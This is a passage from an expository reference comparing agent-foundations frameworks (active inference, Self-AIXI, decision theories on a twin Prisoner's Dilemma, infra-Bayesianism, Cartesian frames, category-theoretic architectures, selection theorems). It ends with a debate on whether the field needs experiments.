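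These answers remove the contradiction, but they explain the creature's behavior mostly by the choice of goal distribution. If we swapped the creature's 0.9 and 0.1, it would choose the hole. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several concerns, including whether such a general theory has empirical content and whether anyone can specify which environment an organism seeks. Expected utility theory also leaves the goals open, since somebody has to supply the utilities. This is a problem for active inference only if its proponents claim to derive an animal's goals from minimizing surprise.

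### When active inference maximizes reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves when active inference and reward maximization lead to the same choices. The paper gives each state *s* a goal probability proportional to exp(*βR*(*s*)), where *R* is the reward and *β* controls how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. As *β* grows without limit, any sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences do so, the remaining terms in the formula for expected free energy determine which one the agent chooses. When the agent can see the state, for example, it chooses the sequence that leaves its future states most uncertain, which the paper describes as keeping options open.

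The theorem requires finitely many states, a finite horizon, known transition probabilities and exact inference. It also covers only sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Suppose the creature can take a shelter worth 0.6 or walk through fog towards a fire worth 1. When the creature arrives, the fog clears and the fire is one step to its left or right, with equal probability. Any fixed plan for reaching the fire, such as "walk, then step left", succeeds half the time and is worth 0.5, so the creature takes the shelter. Walking, looking and then stepping towards the fire always succeeds, so it is the best policy and is worth 1.

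Da Costa and colleagues prove that standard active inference is optimal for a horizon of one step but not for longer horizons. A recursive version, "sophisticated inference", plans a separate response to each state it might reach. As *β* grows without limit, it coincides with backward induction, the usual method of solving such problems from the last step to the first, and is therefore optimal for any finite horizon.

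Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, offers another reason to include the information term. An agent using the standard version plans as if it could not update its beliefs later, so it underestimates the value of information, and the term compensates for this. Wei proves upper bounds on regret with and without the term, and the bound with it is smaller. This doesn't prove that regret itself is smaller, and the assumptions are strong. One is that every observation brings at least 2 nats of information. The cave can supply at most 0.69, so the result doesn't cover even the creature's problem.

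Sophisticated inference already accounts for later updates, so it does not need the compensation. Wei notes that the extra term can then distract the agent from reward unless the preferences are strong enough.

### Does Self-AIXI minimize free energy?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that planning in Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, minimizes expected free energy and maximizes "empowerment". Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future they lead to. An agent with four actions has 2 bits of empowerment if each action leads to a different room, and zero if they all lead to the same room. Variational empowerment approximates this quantity by using a model to infer the actions from their results.

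Two steps of the argument are identities. First, if we turn the values of actions into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, the most valuable action becomes the most probable one. Second, the paper splits the logarithm of a ratio into two parts to separate the information term from the divergence KL(π* ‖ ζ), where π* is AIXI's policy and ζ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions.

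Other steps need assumptions that change the subject:

- Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions. The original rule doesn't contain it, and using it requires the optimal policy, which Self-AIXI doesn't know. With the positive weight in the main text, the addition even lowers the score of actions that π* favours more than ζ does. An appendix at one point makes the weight negative.
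- To connect the divergence with empowerment, they set the probability of the actions, given the resulting future, equal to the policy's own probabilities. For a single action, the future then carries no information about what the agent did, so the information term is zero however much control the agent has. For longer sequences, the term measures how much the actions respond to observations, which is the wrong direction of influence.
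- Their free energy contains no goal distribution, and its information term links actions with futures, not hidden states with observations. It is therefore a different quantity from the expected free energy defined above. They also connect its definition to the form they use with an approximation sign, not an equation.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the divergence goes to zero as Self-AIXI learns, and they interpret this as empowerment reaching its maximum. But the convergence theorem for Self-AIXI is about the value of its policy, and two policies can have the same value and take different actions. Even if the divergence did vanish, this would show only that the agent predicts its own actions correctly, which a prisoner in a locked cell could also do without controlling anything outside it.

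The link between Self-AIXI and active inference is so far only an analogy. Hayashi and Takahashi's equations don't establish their further conclusion that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. Such agents may still seek power because it helps them get reward.

### Markov blankets as boundaries

So far the modeller has decided what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the world. Friston proposes to find the boundary with a "Markov blanket", a term Judea Pearl introduced for Bayesian networks. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. For Friston, the blanket consists of an agent's sensory and active states, which separate its internal states from the outside world.

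The main criticism, which Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues have made at length, is that this treats a property of a model as a property of the world. Every variable in every Bayesian network has a blanket, including variables that nobody would call agents. If rain wets the pavement and wet pavement is slippery, then "wet" is the blanket of "slippery", even though slipperiness doesn't sense anything. The blanket also changes when we add or remove variables, as does the result of Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

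Memory causes a further difficulty. Suppose the creature remembers the mist but can no longer see it. Its memory is still evidence about the cave, even for someone who knows everything it is sensing and doing now. Its current observations and actions therefore don't separate its internal states from the world. The whole history of its observations and actions does separate them, if the internal states and the world were independent to begin with. But that history is the boundary of an ordinary dualistic agent, and such a boundary exists between any two systems that interact only through a fixed channel.

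Defenders reply that scientists always use models to draw boundaries, and that the free energy principle claims only that certain systems behave as if they were making inferences. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), for example, shows that the most likely paths of a class of physical systems "will look as if" they maximize information gain while minimizing cost. With this reply, defenders avoid the charge of confusing the model with the world, but they give up the claim to have found the agent's real boundary. A Markov blanket is then one of many possible ways to divide agent from environment, and Cartesian frames treat such divisions this way from the start.

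## The frameworks' assumptions compared on one game

This section compares the frameworks on a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program. As in the first section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its opponent gets 0. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own illustrations. Whether an agent cooperates depends mainly on what it assumes about the other copy's move when it considers changing its own.

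### Independent moves and matching moves

As the first section showed, defecting has a higher expected payoff than cooperating if the other player cooperates with a fixed probability *p* (1 + 4*p* against 3*p*). A dualistic agent therefore defects if all its hypotheses treat the other player's move as independent of its own. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a causal agent defects against its psychological twin for the same reason.

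If the moves instead match with probability *q*, whichever move the agent makes, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*q*, so an evidential agent cooperates when *q* exceeds 5/7. If the moves match 90% of the time, for example, cooperation earns 2.7 and defection 1.4. The copy therefore doesn't have to be exact, which answers a common objection, mentioned in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), that people seldom meet identical copies of themselves.

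The agent needs a way to determine *q*. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that an evidential procedure can't decide without explicit probabilities for the common causes of the two moves, such as both players having studied decision theory. Suppose the other player is a copy with probability α and otherwise cooperates with probability *s*, and the agent's own move is no evidence about whether the other player is a copy. Cooperation then earns 3α + 3(1 − α)*s*, and defection earns 1 + 4(1 − α)*s*. For *s* = 1/2, the agent cooperates if α exceeds 3/7 (about 43%). The threshold is 1/3 if non-copies never cooperate and 1/2 if they always do.

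Correlated moves are not enough for cooperation. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared device sends each player a private recommendation, and no player gains by ignoring it. If the device told both players to cooperate and both obeyed, their moves would always match. But a player who considers defecting assumes that the other will still obey, and so expects 5 from defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contrasts correlated equilibria with embedded equilibria, in which a player's deviation can be evidence that the other player deviates too.

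An agent that is certain it will cooperate can't condition on its own defection, because that event has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by taking a limit. Suppose the agent gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. The probability that the other player defects, given that the agent does, is then ε/ε = 1 however small ε is, so defection is worth 1. But the agent could give the probability ε to the outcome in which it alone defects. These beliefs also approach certainty of mutual cooperation as ε shrinks, but they make defection worth 5. Whether the agent should cooperate therefore depends on its beliefs about a move it never makes.

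### Worst cases and proofs

An infra-Bayesian agent compares actions by their worst cases. If it knows only that the other player's move is independent of its own, it defects, because defection earns at least 1 and cooperation might earn 0. Better information about *p* doesn't change its choice. If it knows that *p* is at least 0.9, for example, cooperation guarantees an average of 2.7 and defection guarantees 4.6.

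If the agent's only hypothesis is that the moves match, it compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. The Nirvana trick can express this hypothesis with two environments, one in which the twin cooperates and one in which the twin defects. An evidential agent that gave no credence to mismatched moves would also cooperate. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* made the equivalent point about Newcomb's problem.

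Under the worst-case rule, an agent can also cooperate where it would defect if it used an ordinary estimate. Suppose the agent knows only that *q* lies between 0.4 and 1. Cooperation earns at least 1.2 (at *q* = 0.4) and defection at least 1 (at *q* = 1), so the agent cooperates. If it knew *q* was 0.6, it would defect, because cooperation would earn 1.8 and defection 2.6.

Two FairBots earn 3 each without estimating *p* or *q*, because each proves that the other cooperates. If neither could read the other's code, they would find no proofs and earn 1 each.

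### Intervening on the act, the policy or the algorithm

In a causal diagram, an agent defects if it intervenes on its own act and cooperates if it intervenes on the shared algorithm. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that intervening on the algorithm is less straightforward than it looks.

In MacDermott and colleagues' diagram of the twins, the source code compiles into a separate policy for each player, and each policy determines a move. If the agent intervenes on its own policy, its own move changes but the twin's doesn't, because the twin's policy is not an effect of the agent's. An agent that chooses a policy instead of an act therefore still defects. It cooperates only if the intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call a model with such interventions "logical-causal",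 as opposed to an ordinary physical one, and say that nobody has yet formalized the idea adequately.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the prediction depends on the agent's policy. "Updateless" causal decision theory, which chooses a policy without conditioning on what the agent observes, takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin.

The twin game also doesn't test whether an agent should condition on its observations, because the agent observes nothing before moving. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the first box holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in the second if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes, and MacDermott and colleagues calculate that these agents win about $11,000 on average. If they could commit beforehand to taking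 only the second box when it is full, they would average about $990,000. Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about this problem even though they agree about the twin game.

### Frameworks with no verdict of their own

In a Cartesian frame where the agent is the pair of players, the agent can ensure mutual cooperation because one of its options is for both players to cooperate. If the agent is only one player, it can't ensure this, because its row for cooperation includes the world where the other player defects.

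The frame for one player also needs a world for every combination of moves, including two that exact copies can never produce. Without those two worlds, the natural agent is the shared program, which has two options and can ensure mutual cooperation. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether you think you control both copies' actions or only your own depends on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". But frames include no rule for choosing among an agent's options, so they don't imply that even the shared program should cooperate.

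In a factored space whose only factor is the choice of program, the two moves have the same history, so they are not structurally independent and neither comes strictly before the other. To an observer who doesn't know the program, the shared move is also a natural latent, because either copy's move reveals it and the two moves are independent given it. Both theories describe how the moves are related, but neither includes a rule for choosing one.

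A logical inductor also has no rule for choosing a move. Over a long series of such games, its price for "these two copies make the same move" approaches $1, because each such sentence is an easy theorem. An evidential agent could use the inductor's prices, but prices conditional on a move the agent almost never makes are unreliable.

Active inference has a choice rule, but what the agent chooses depends on its model. If the utilities are the payoffs, the agent defects when its model treats the moves as independent and cooperates when its model gives them a probability above 5/7 of matching. The information term makes no difference if the other player's move is the only hidden quantity, because the agent can infer that move from its own payoff whichever move it makes. For *q* = 0.9, both moves provide 0.33 nats of information.

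### The assumptions side by side

The table lists each framework's assumptions and the kind of theorem it provides. A theorem "with rates" bounds the error or regret after a given amount of experience, while a theorem "in the limit" only guarantees that the error eventually becomes small.

| Framework | Agent's boundary | Form of belief | Computing power assumed | Kind of theorem | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
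| AIXI | Fixed channel of actions and percepts | Prior over computable environments | Unlimited | Bound on total prediction loss; no comparable bound on regret | Agents like itself |
| Self-predicting agents with oracles | Same channel, but the agent also predicts its own actions | Prior over policies and environments, or over whole universes | An oracle | Bound on total prediction loss; equilibrium in the limit | Being smaller than the world |
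| Proof-based programs | Source code that others can read | Theorems | Unlimited, or a large fixed budget | Exact | Degrees of belief, hidden code |
| Logical induction | None | Prices of sentences | Computable but very slow | In the limit | Goals and actions |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Fixed channel, except in the physicalist version | Sets of distributions | Usually unlimited; polynomial time for one class of bandits | Regret with rates | Recovery from irreversible mistakes |
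| Causal influence diagrams | Decision nodes among given variables | Causal network | Not modelled | Exact at zero regret, otherwise with error bounds | How the agent stores its model |
| Cartesian frames | Any division of the world | None | Not modelled | Exact | Probabilities and a choice rule |
| Factored spaces | None | Distributions with independent factors | Not modelled | Exact, for finite spaces | Goals and a choice rule |
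| Natural latents and condensation | None | One distribution over shared observations | Not modelled | Exact, or with error bounds | Actions, goals and the work of translation |
| Active inference | Chosen by the modeller | Approximate posterior and a goal distribution | Limited for updating beliefs | Reward maximization in the limit of strong preferences | The origin of the goals |

### Wide hypothesis classes against useful rates

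Using a wide class of hypotheses reduces predictive accuracy surprisingly little. AIXI's loss bound depends on the length of the true environment's program, not on the size of the class. The infra-Bayesian forecaster's bound on total inaccuracy is only about 700 for 2^1000 hypotheses, if we allow a 1% chance that the bound fails.

For action, even two hypotheses can rule out a useful rate. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against one of two opponents. From the second round on, the first opponent always cooperates if the agent opened with cooperation, and otherwise always defects. The second does the reverse. An agent that opens correctly can defect from then on and earn 5 per round, while one that opens wrongly earns at most 1. An agent that opens with a coin flip still loses an average of 2 per round compared with opening correctly, and it can't recover this loss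 by learning later which opponent it faces.

We can avoid the problem by excluding such irreversible choices from the class, as Appel and Kosoy do in the setting for their regret bounds. We can also lower the benchmark by using a hypothesis that leaves the opponent's behaviour entirely open. This hypothesis guarantees only 1 per round, so an agent that always defects has no regret against it from the start, but that agent also earns only 1 per round against its own twin.

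Theorems in the limit allow wider classes but may not show how long learning takes. The convergence theorem for embedded agents guarantees that play eventually stays close to an equilibrium, but doesn't estimate when. In the earlier example from Meulemans and colleagues, two copies that start by defecting switch to cooperation once *m*, the prior probability that a random policy would have defected in every round so far, is low enough. If each copy gives the copy hypothesis a prior weight of 1%, they switch after 7 rounds when *m* halves every round, but only after about 100 when *m* falls like 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of rounds so far. If *m* never falls below about 1%, they never switch.

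### Self-reference against computability

A computable agent's hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. As Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, so it can't consider the exact hypothesis that the other player is its twin.

AIXI may not need a correct model of an exact twin to predict its moves. An environment that returns the agent's own move has a very short program, so AIXI gives this "mirror" hypothesis some weight. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical AIXI agents that break ties the same way always make matching moves. The mirror hypothesis predicts all of these moves correctly, so each agent's total prediction loss is bounded. Whether the agents cooperate depends on how much weight they give the mirror hypothesis compared with hypotheses in which the opponent defects regardless of what they do.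 If the twin has different payoffs or information, the agents' moves may differ, and the mirror hypothesis then fails.

Agents with a reflective oracle can model such an opponent, but with no useful bound on running time. FairBotₖ needs only a finite proof search, but it answers only one question about its opponent. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the opponent's behaviour partly unspecified, but its guarantees are then weaker.

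Beliefs that couple the agent with its opponent also loosen the bound on prediction loss when the two are not alike. In the earlier example with two policies and an even chance of facing a copy, the universe with two cooperators has a prior weight of 0.375, so the total prediction loss is at most about 1.4 bits, compared with 2 bits if the agent treated the policies as independent. If a cooperator faces a defector, however, the bound is 3 bits instead of 2. These are upper bounds, so the actual losses may differ less.

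### Generality against having a choice rule

Cartesian frames and natural latents apply to many kinds of systems partly because they don't assume any particular way of choosing. Saying what the twins should do requires such an assumption, and observing the game doesn't supply it. MacDermott and colleagues describe the information each decision theory requires. An evidential agent can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents, while a causal agent needs a randomized trial that assigns moves unpredictably.

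Suppose we watch 1,000 pairs of near-copies, and 900 pairs make matching moves. An evidential agent estimates *q* at 0.9 and cooperates. In each of another 1,000 pairs, we assign one player's move at random without telling the other player. The other player cooperates equally often whichever move we assign, so a causal agent defects. Both agents have learned something true, and more data of either kind would only make them more confident in their different choices.

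An agent that follows functional decision theory needs to know what would happen if every instance of its code compiled differently. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how it could learn this, even in principle. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute, which needs only observational data and seems to differ from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined.

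*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* sets a higher standard, which requires a procedure that finds the best action in every setting, even when there is no clear line between agent and environment. None of the frameworks in the table meets it. Those with a choice rule can apply it only after certain events have been singled out as the agent's actions. Cartesian frames allow many ways to divide agent from environment, but they have no choice rule.

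## Attempts at a common framework, and doubts about the method

The previous section translated one game into each framework by hand. A common mathematical language could make such comparisons systematic, and one recent proposal uses category theory for this. Wentworth instead uses selection theorems to look for properties that any successful agent must have, whatever formalism describes it. Both approaches are mathematical, and critics doubt that mathematics alone can show what an agent is.

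### Agent designs as objects in a category

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow, and every object has an arrow that changes nothing. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) uses a car assembly line as its introductory example. We can treat the stages of the half-built car as objects and steps such as "position the wheel" and "tighten its bolts" as arrows. These two steps compose in that order, but not in reverse.

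A functor is a map between categories that preserves composition. A functor from the plan to a real factory assigns a procedure to each step. A worker or a robot might tighten the bolts, but the procedure for two consecutive steps must be the procedure for the first followed by the procedure for the second.

In this framework, the plan of an agent is an "architecture" with three layers:

- The syntax says which modules the agent has and how they connect.
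- The knowledge layer says what kinds of knowledge the agent can hold and what it can do with them.
- The constraints are conditions that every actual agent with this architecture must meet.

Two doctors can share a syntax, in that both examine patients, choose treatments and check the results, but differ in the knowledge layer. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can conclude that a single diagnosis covers two diseases, while the other can only lower the treatment's estimated success rate, say from 80% to 60%.

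An agent is a pair of functors, one from the syntax and one from the knowledge layer, into a category of concrete systems, such as sets and functions. Together the functors must satisfy the constraints. In the architecture for reinforcement learning, one arrow takes a state and the agent's parameters to an action, another takes a state and an action to an experience, and a third uses the experience to update the parameters. Q-learning implements this architecture with a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Suppose an action has the value 2 in the table, and the agent takes it, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action has the value 3. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the entry becomes 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2) = 2.17, and all other entries stay the same.

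A map from architecture A to architecture B translates A's modules, knowledge and constraints into B's. We can then treat any agent of B as a candidate agent of A by translating A's plan into B's and using B's realization. For example, a causal reinforcement learner stores a causal model separately from its policy parameters. If we map the single parameter store of ordinary reinforcement learning to this pair, the causal learner becomes a candidate ordinary learner. But ordinary reinforcement learning requires the store to encode expected future reward, and the pair might not. De los Riscos and colleagues therefore single out the maps under which every agent of B also satisfies A's constraints. Such a map could carry a result from one framework to another.

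### Has the categorical language moved a theorem yet?

The paper describes four architectures in this language: reinforcement learning, causal reinforcement learning, schema-based learning and AIXI. A schema-based learner keeps its knowledge in many small units that it can create, combine and refine separately. Active inference is planned but not yet included.

Only ordinary reinforcement learning has formal constraints so far. Its stored knowledge must represent expected future reward, its updates must aim at consistent estimates, its policy must use those estimates, and the next experience must depend only on the current state and action. For AIXI, de los Riscos and colleagues state the corresponding conditions, including the universal class of hypotheses and the preference for simpler ones, only in words. They acknowledge that the formal part doesn't yet distinguish AIXI from a generic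 Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with only two hypotheses would fit the same diagram, so the diagram isn't enough to prove AIXI's bound on prediction loss, which requires the true environment to have positive weight.

Neural networks cause a different problem, because the framework requires an update of the agent's parameters to match the intended update of its knowledge exactly. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and gives two actions the values *w* and 2*w*. Raising the first value from 1 to 1.1 also raises the second from 2 to 2.2, whereas Q-learning's table would leave the second at 2. Most networks therefore fail the exact condition, and de los Riscos and colleagues leave a weaker one to future work.

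Nobody has yet used this approach to carry a theorem from one framework to another. The paper says that it has no non-trivial results and no theory of how properties transfer between architectures. An appendix states 17 theorems and a corollary without proofs. Several are general facts about categories, with no specific content about agents. At least one seems false as stated. Under that theorem, if a map sends every constraint of A to a constraint of B, then every agent of A yields an agent of B, but B may have further constraints that no agent of A meets. Another statement, that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules, would be a real result about an agent if somebody proved it.

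Category theory has been more useful for Cartesian frames than for AIXI, because existing theorems about Chu spaces apply to them. The frames and Chu spaces both already had complete definitions. To translate AIXI, someone would first have to express its distinguishing conditions in category-theoretic terms, which is probably most of the work.

### Selection theorems

In a coherence argument, an agent without a certain property does badly by some standard, so it ought to have the property. In a selection theorem, some process, such as evolution, a market or the training of a neural network, weeds out agents without the property, so we should expect the agents we find to have it.

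The Kelly criterion, an old result about betting, has this second form. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bettors can repeatedly bet on heads at even odds. A bettor who always stakes 20% of their money multiplies it by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. In the long run, their wealth grows by about 2% per bet, while a bettor who always stakes half loses about 3% per bet. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after ten bets is only 0.6%. Among bettors who always stake a fixed share, the one who stakes 20% eventually gets ahead of all the others and stays ahead. The process selects for people who bet as if they maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth.

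Coherence arguments don't single out this bettor, because the one who stakes everything has a valid utility function, money, and violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The money-pump argument becomes a selection theorem only when we add a process that offers the exploitative trades and removes the agents that lose money on them, such as a training environment in which agents with less money earn less reward.

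The theorems that recover a world-model from an agent's choices also count as instances, if we add the premise that training favours low regret. Wentworth also hopes for results about internal structure. He has set out to prove that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably searches over an internal model of the world. A huge lookup table could behave identically without searching, so the theorem would need another premise, perhaps a limit on memory, that makes such tables rare.

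A selection theorem requires a formal standard of success but no particular formalism for the agent, so it applies to any bacterium, trained network or infra-Bayesian agent that meets the standard. However, the frameworks use different standards. For example, infra-Bayesian regret uses a lower benchmark than the world-model theorems do.

### Does the field need experiments?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its researchers study something in the real world, as scientists do, but they work almost entirely by trying to formulate and prove theorems, and they don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair says he has never felt that he needed an experiment next. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday observation is compatible with many theories of matter. With AI systems, he argues, we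 already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, but don't understand their consequences. He also thinks that existing AI models are uninformative for his purpose because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that building a powerful agent just to test it would be too dangerous.

The longest reader reply to *Agent foundations* argues that most elegant mathematics never describes anything outside itself, and that people remember the exceptions. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions fit any real system. Researchers can already study humans and current AI models, and the critic sees little reason to trust a theory of agency about the first really powerful systems if it explains nothing about either. The critic most wants to know how far such systems resemble agents at all, and thinks this requires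 data. Another reader compares the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also beyond the reach of experiment.

A defender points out that many basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and the Turing machine, came from thinking rather than experiments, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answers that experiments later corrected or confirmed the successful ideas.

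Altair then narrowed his claim, explaining that by "experiments" he meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't have one to test. Cole Wyeth, who worked on several of the results about AIXI, had expected language models to approximate Solomonoff's predictor from the examples in their input, without further training, and reports that they apparently do. He calls the connection very loose.

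Separating normative from descriptive claims resolves part of this dispute. We can prove that two FairBots cooperate without running an experiment, because the programs are fully specified. We can only find out by observation whether a trained network has a grain of truth about its opponents. The critics are right about descriptive claims like this one, which are the ones that matter for applying the theory to existing systems.

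Some of the field's theories have been tested on existing systems, so critics go too far when they suggest that the field has no connection to them. Richens, Abel and colleagues extracted world-models from trained agents, and Kirchner calculated condensation scores for features of small language models. These tests are still narrow, since each checks a consequence of one theory and none compares how well two frameworks describe the same system.

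One reader suggests a position between the two, that agents may resemble the subjects of complex-systems research, where some theorems hold but much of the behaviour has to be observed or simulated. The reader's example is Kleiber's law, which describes how animals' metabolic rates grow with body mass. Geoffrey West and colleagues explained it mathematically through the networks that distribute resources inside a body, but they had the observed law to guide them.

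### The comparison with computability theory

Altair's favourite precedent is the theory of computation. People designed the first programming languages capable of any computation before they built computers with that capability, and much of the theory of quantum computing came before the machines. He also suggests that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers dispute this, and they seem to be right, since Turing's 1936 paper addressed David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements of logic are provable. Altair replied that this was still his impression, though he wasn't very confident. The correction weakens his claim about Turing's motive, but not his point that the theory needed no experiments.

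In the precedent, very different definitions were also proved equivalent, which has not happened in agent foundations. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computability in several ways. Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Alonzo Church used a notation for functions that take other functions as inputs. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations such as *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1, which together define addition. By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that the same functions are computable under all three definitions.

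Such proofs work by simulation. One writes a Turing machine that evaluates Church's expressions and, for any given Turing machine, an expression that imitates it. Then a result about what no Turing machine can compute is also a result about Church's notation and Gödel's equations. The translation preserves which functions are computable, though not the number of steps a calculation takes. The agreement between such different definitions also gave people evidence, though not proof, that the definitions captured the ordinary idea of a calculation.

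Nobody has proved a comparable equivalence for the frameworks in this reference. One obstacle is that they define different kinds of things. Each definition of computability specifies a set of functions on whole numbers, so mathematicians could compare the sets. By contrast, AIXI is a policy, a logical inductor is a sequence of prices, and a Cartesian frame is a matrix. Partial links exist, such as the one between natural latents and condensation, but they connect theories that already describe similar objects.

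Frameworks that give comparable answers can still disagree. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, an evidential agent cooperates and a causal agent defects. The two rules choose different moves in the same game, so no proof could show that they are equivalent.

The critic in the discussion of *Agent foundations* adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. This is possible but hard to assess in advance, just as nobody knew before 1936 that the definitions of computability would agree.

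### Is agency one natural subject?

In a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong about a research plan by Wentworth, Garrabrant gave a reason to expect convergence. He divides MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras, which he names after Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001–2013), Benja Fallenstein (2014–2016) and himself (from 2017). The people involved changed almost completely between eras, but he thinks all three groups, and Wentworth too, worked on roughly the same subject. He thinks this happened because agency in general is a natural topic that different researchers arrive at, rather than because each group handed the topic to the next.

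Wentworth agreed that some general theory of agency lay behind all three eras, but denied that developing it had been the main aim for most of that time. Much of Yudkowsky's early writing, for instance, was about how people could think better. Garrabrant then suggested that they might disagree about how central self-reference is to agency. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may be an agent in Wentworth's sense, while much of MIRI's work concerned agents that reason about themselves.

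Garrabrant acknowledged that if MIRI had nearly the same target as Wentworth, then MIRI's slow progress counts against Wentworth's prospects. He suggested that Wentworth treat that record as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's own programme for half as long. He didn't consider this very strong evidence, because on average only about four researchers at MIRI had worked publicly on the subject over the previous decade.

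This history is weak evidence that agency is a natural subject. The three groups belonged to one organization, and ideas could have passed between them through papers, conversations and hiring even though the staff changed. Independent work by people with different aims would be more persuasive. Even then, agreement that agency is worth studying would be weaker evidence than the 1930s proofs that different definitions of computability were equivalent.

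A reader of *Agent foundations* doubts that there is a single theory to converge on. The reader sees the study of thinking as an already broad field that includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic, Darwin on evolution and Chomsky on syntax. The reader expects it to keep growing new branches, as mathematics does, and thinks some of its questions may never have a final answer.
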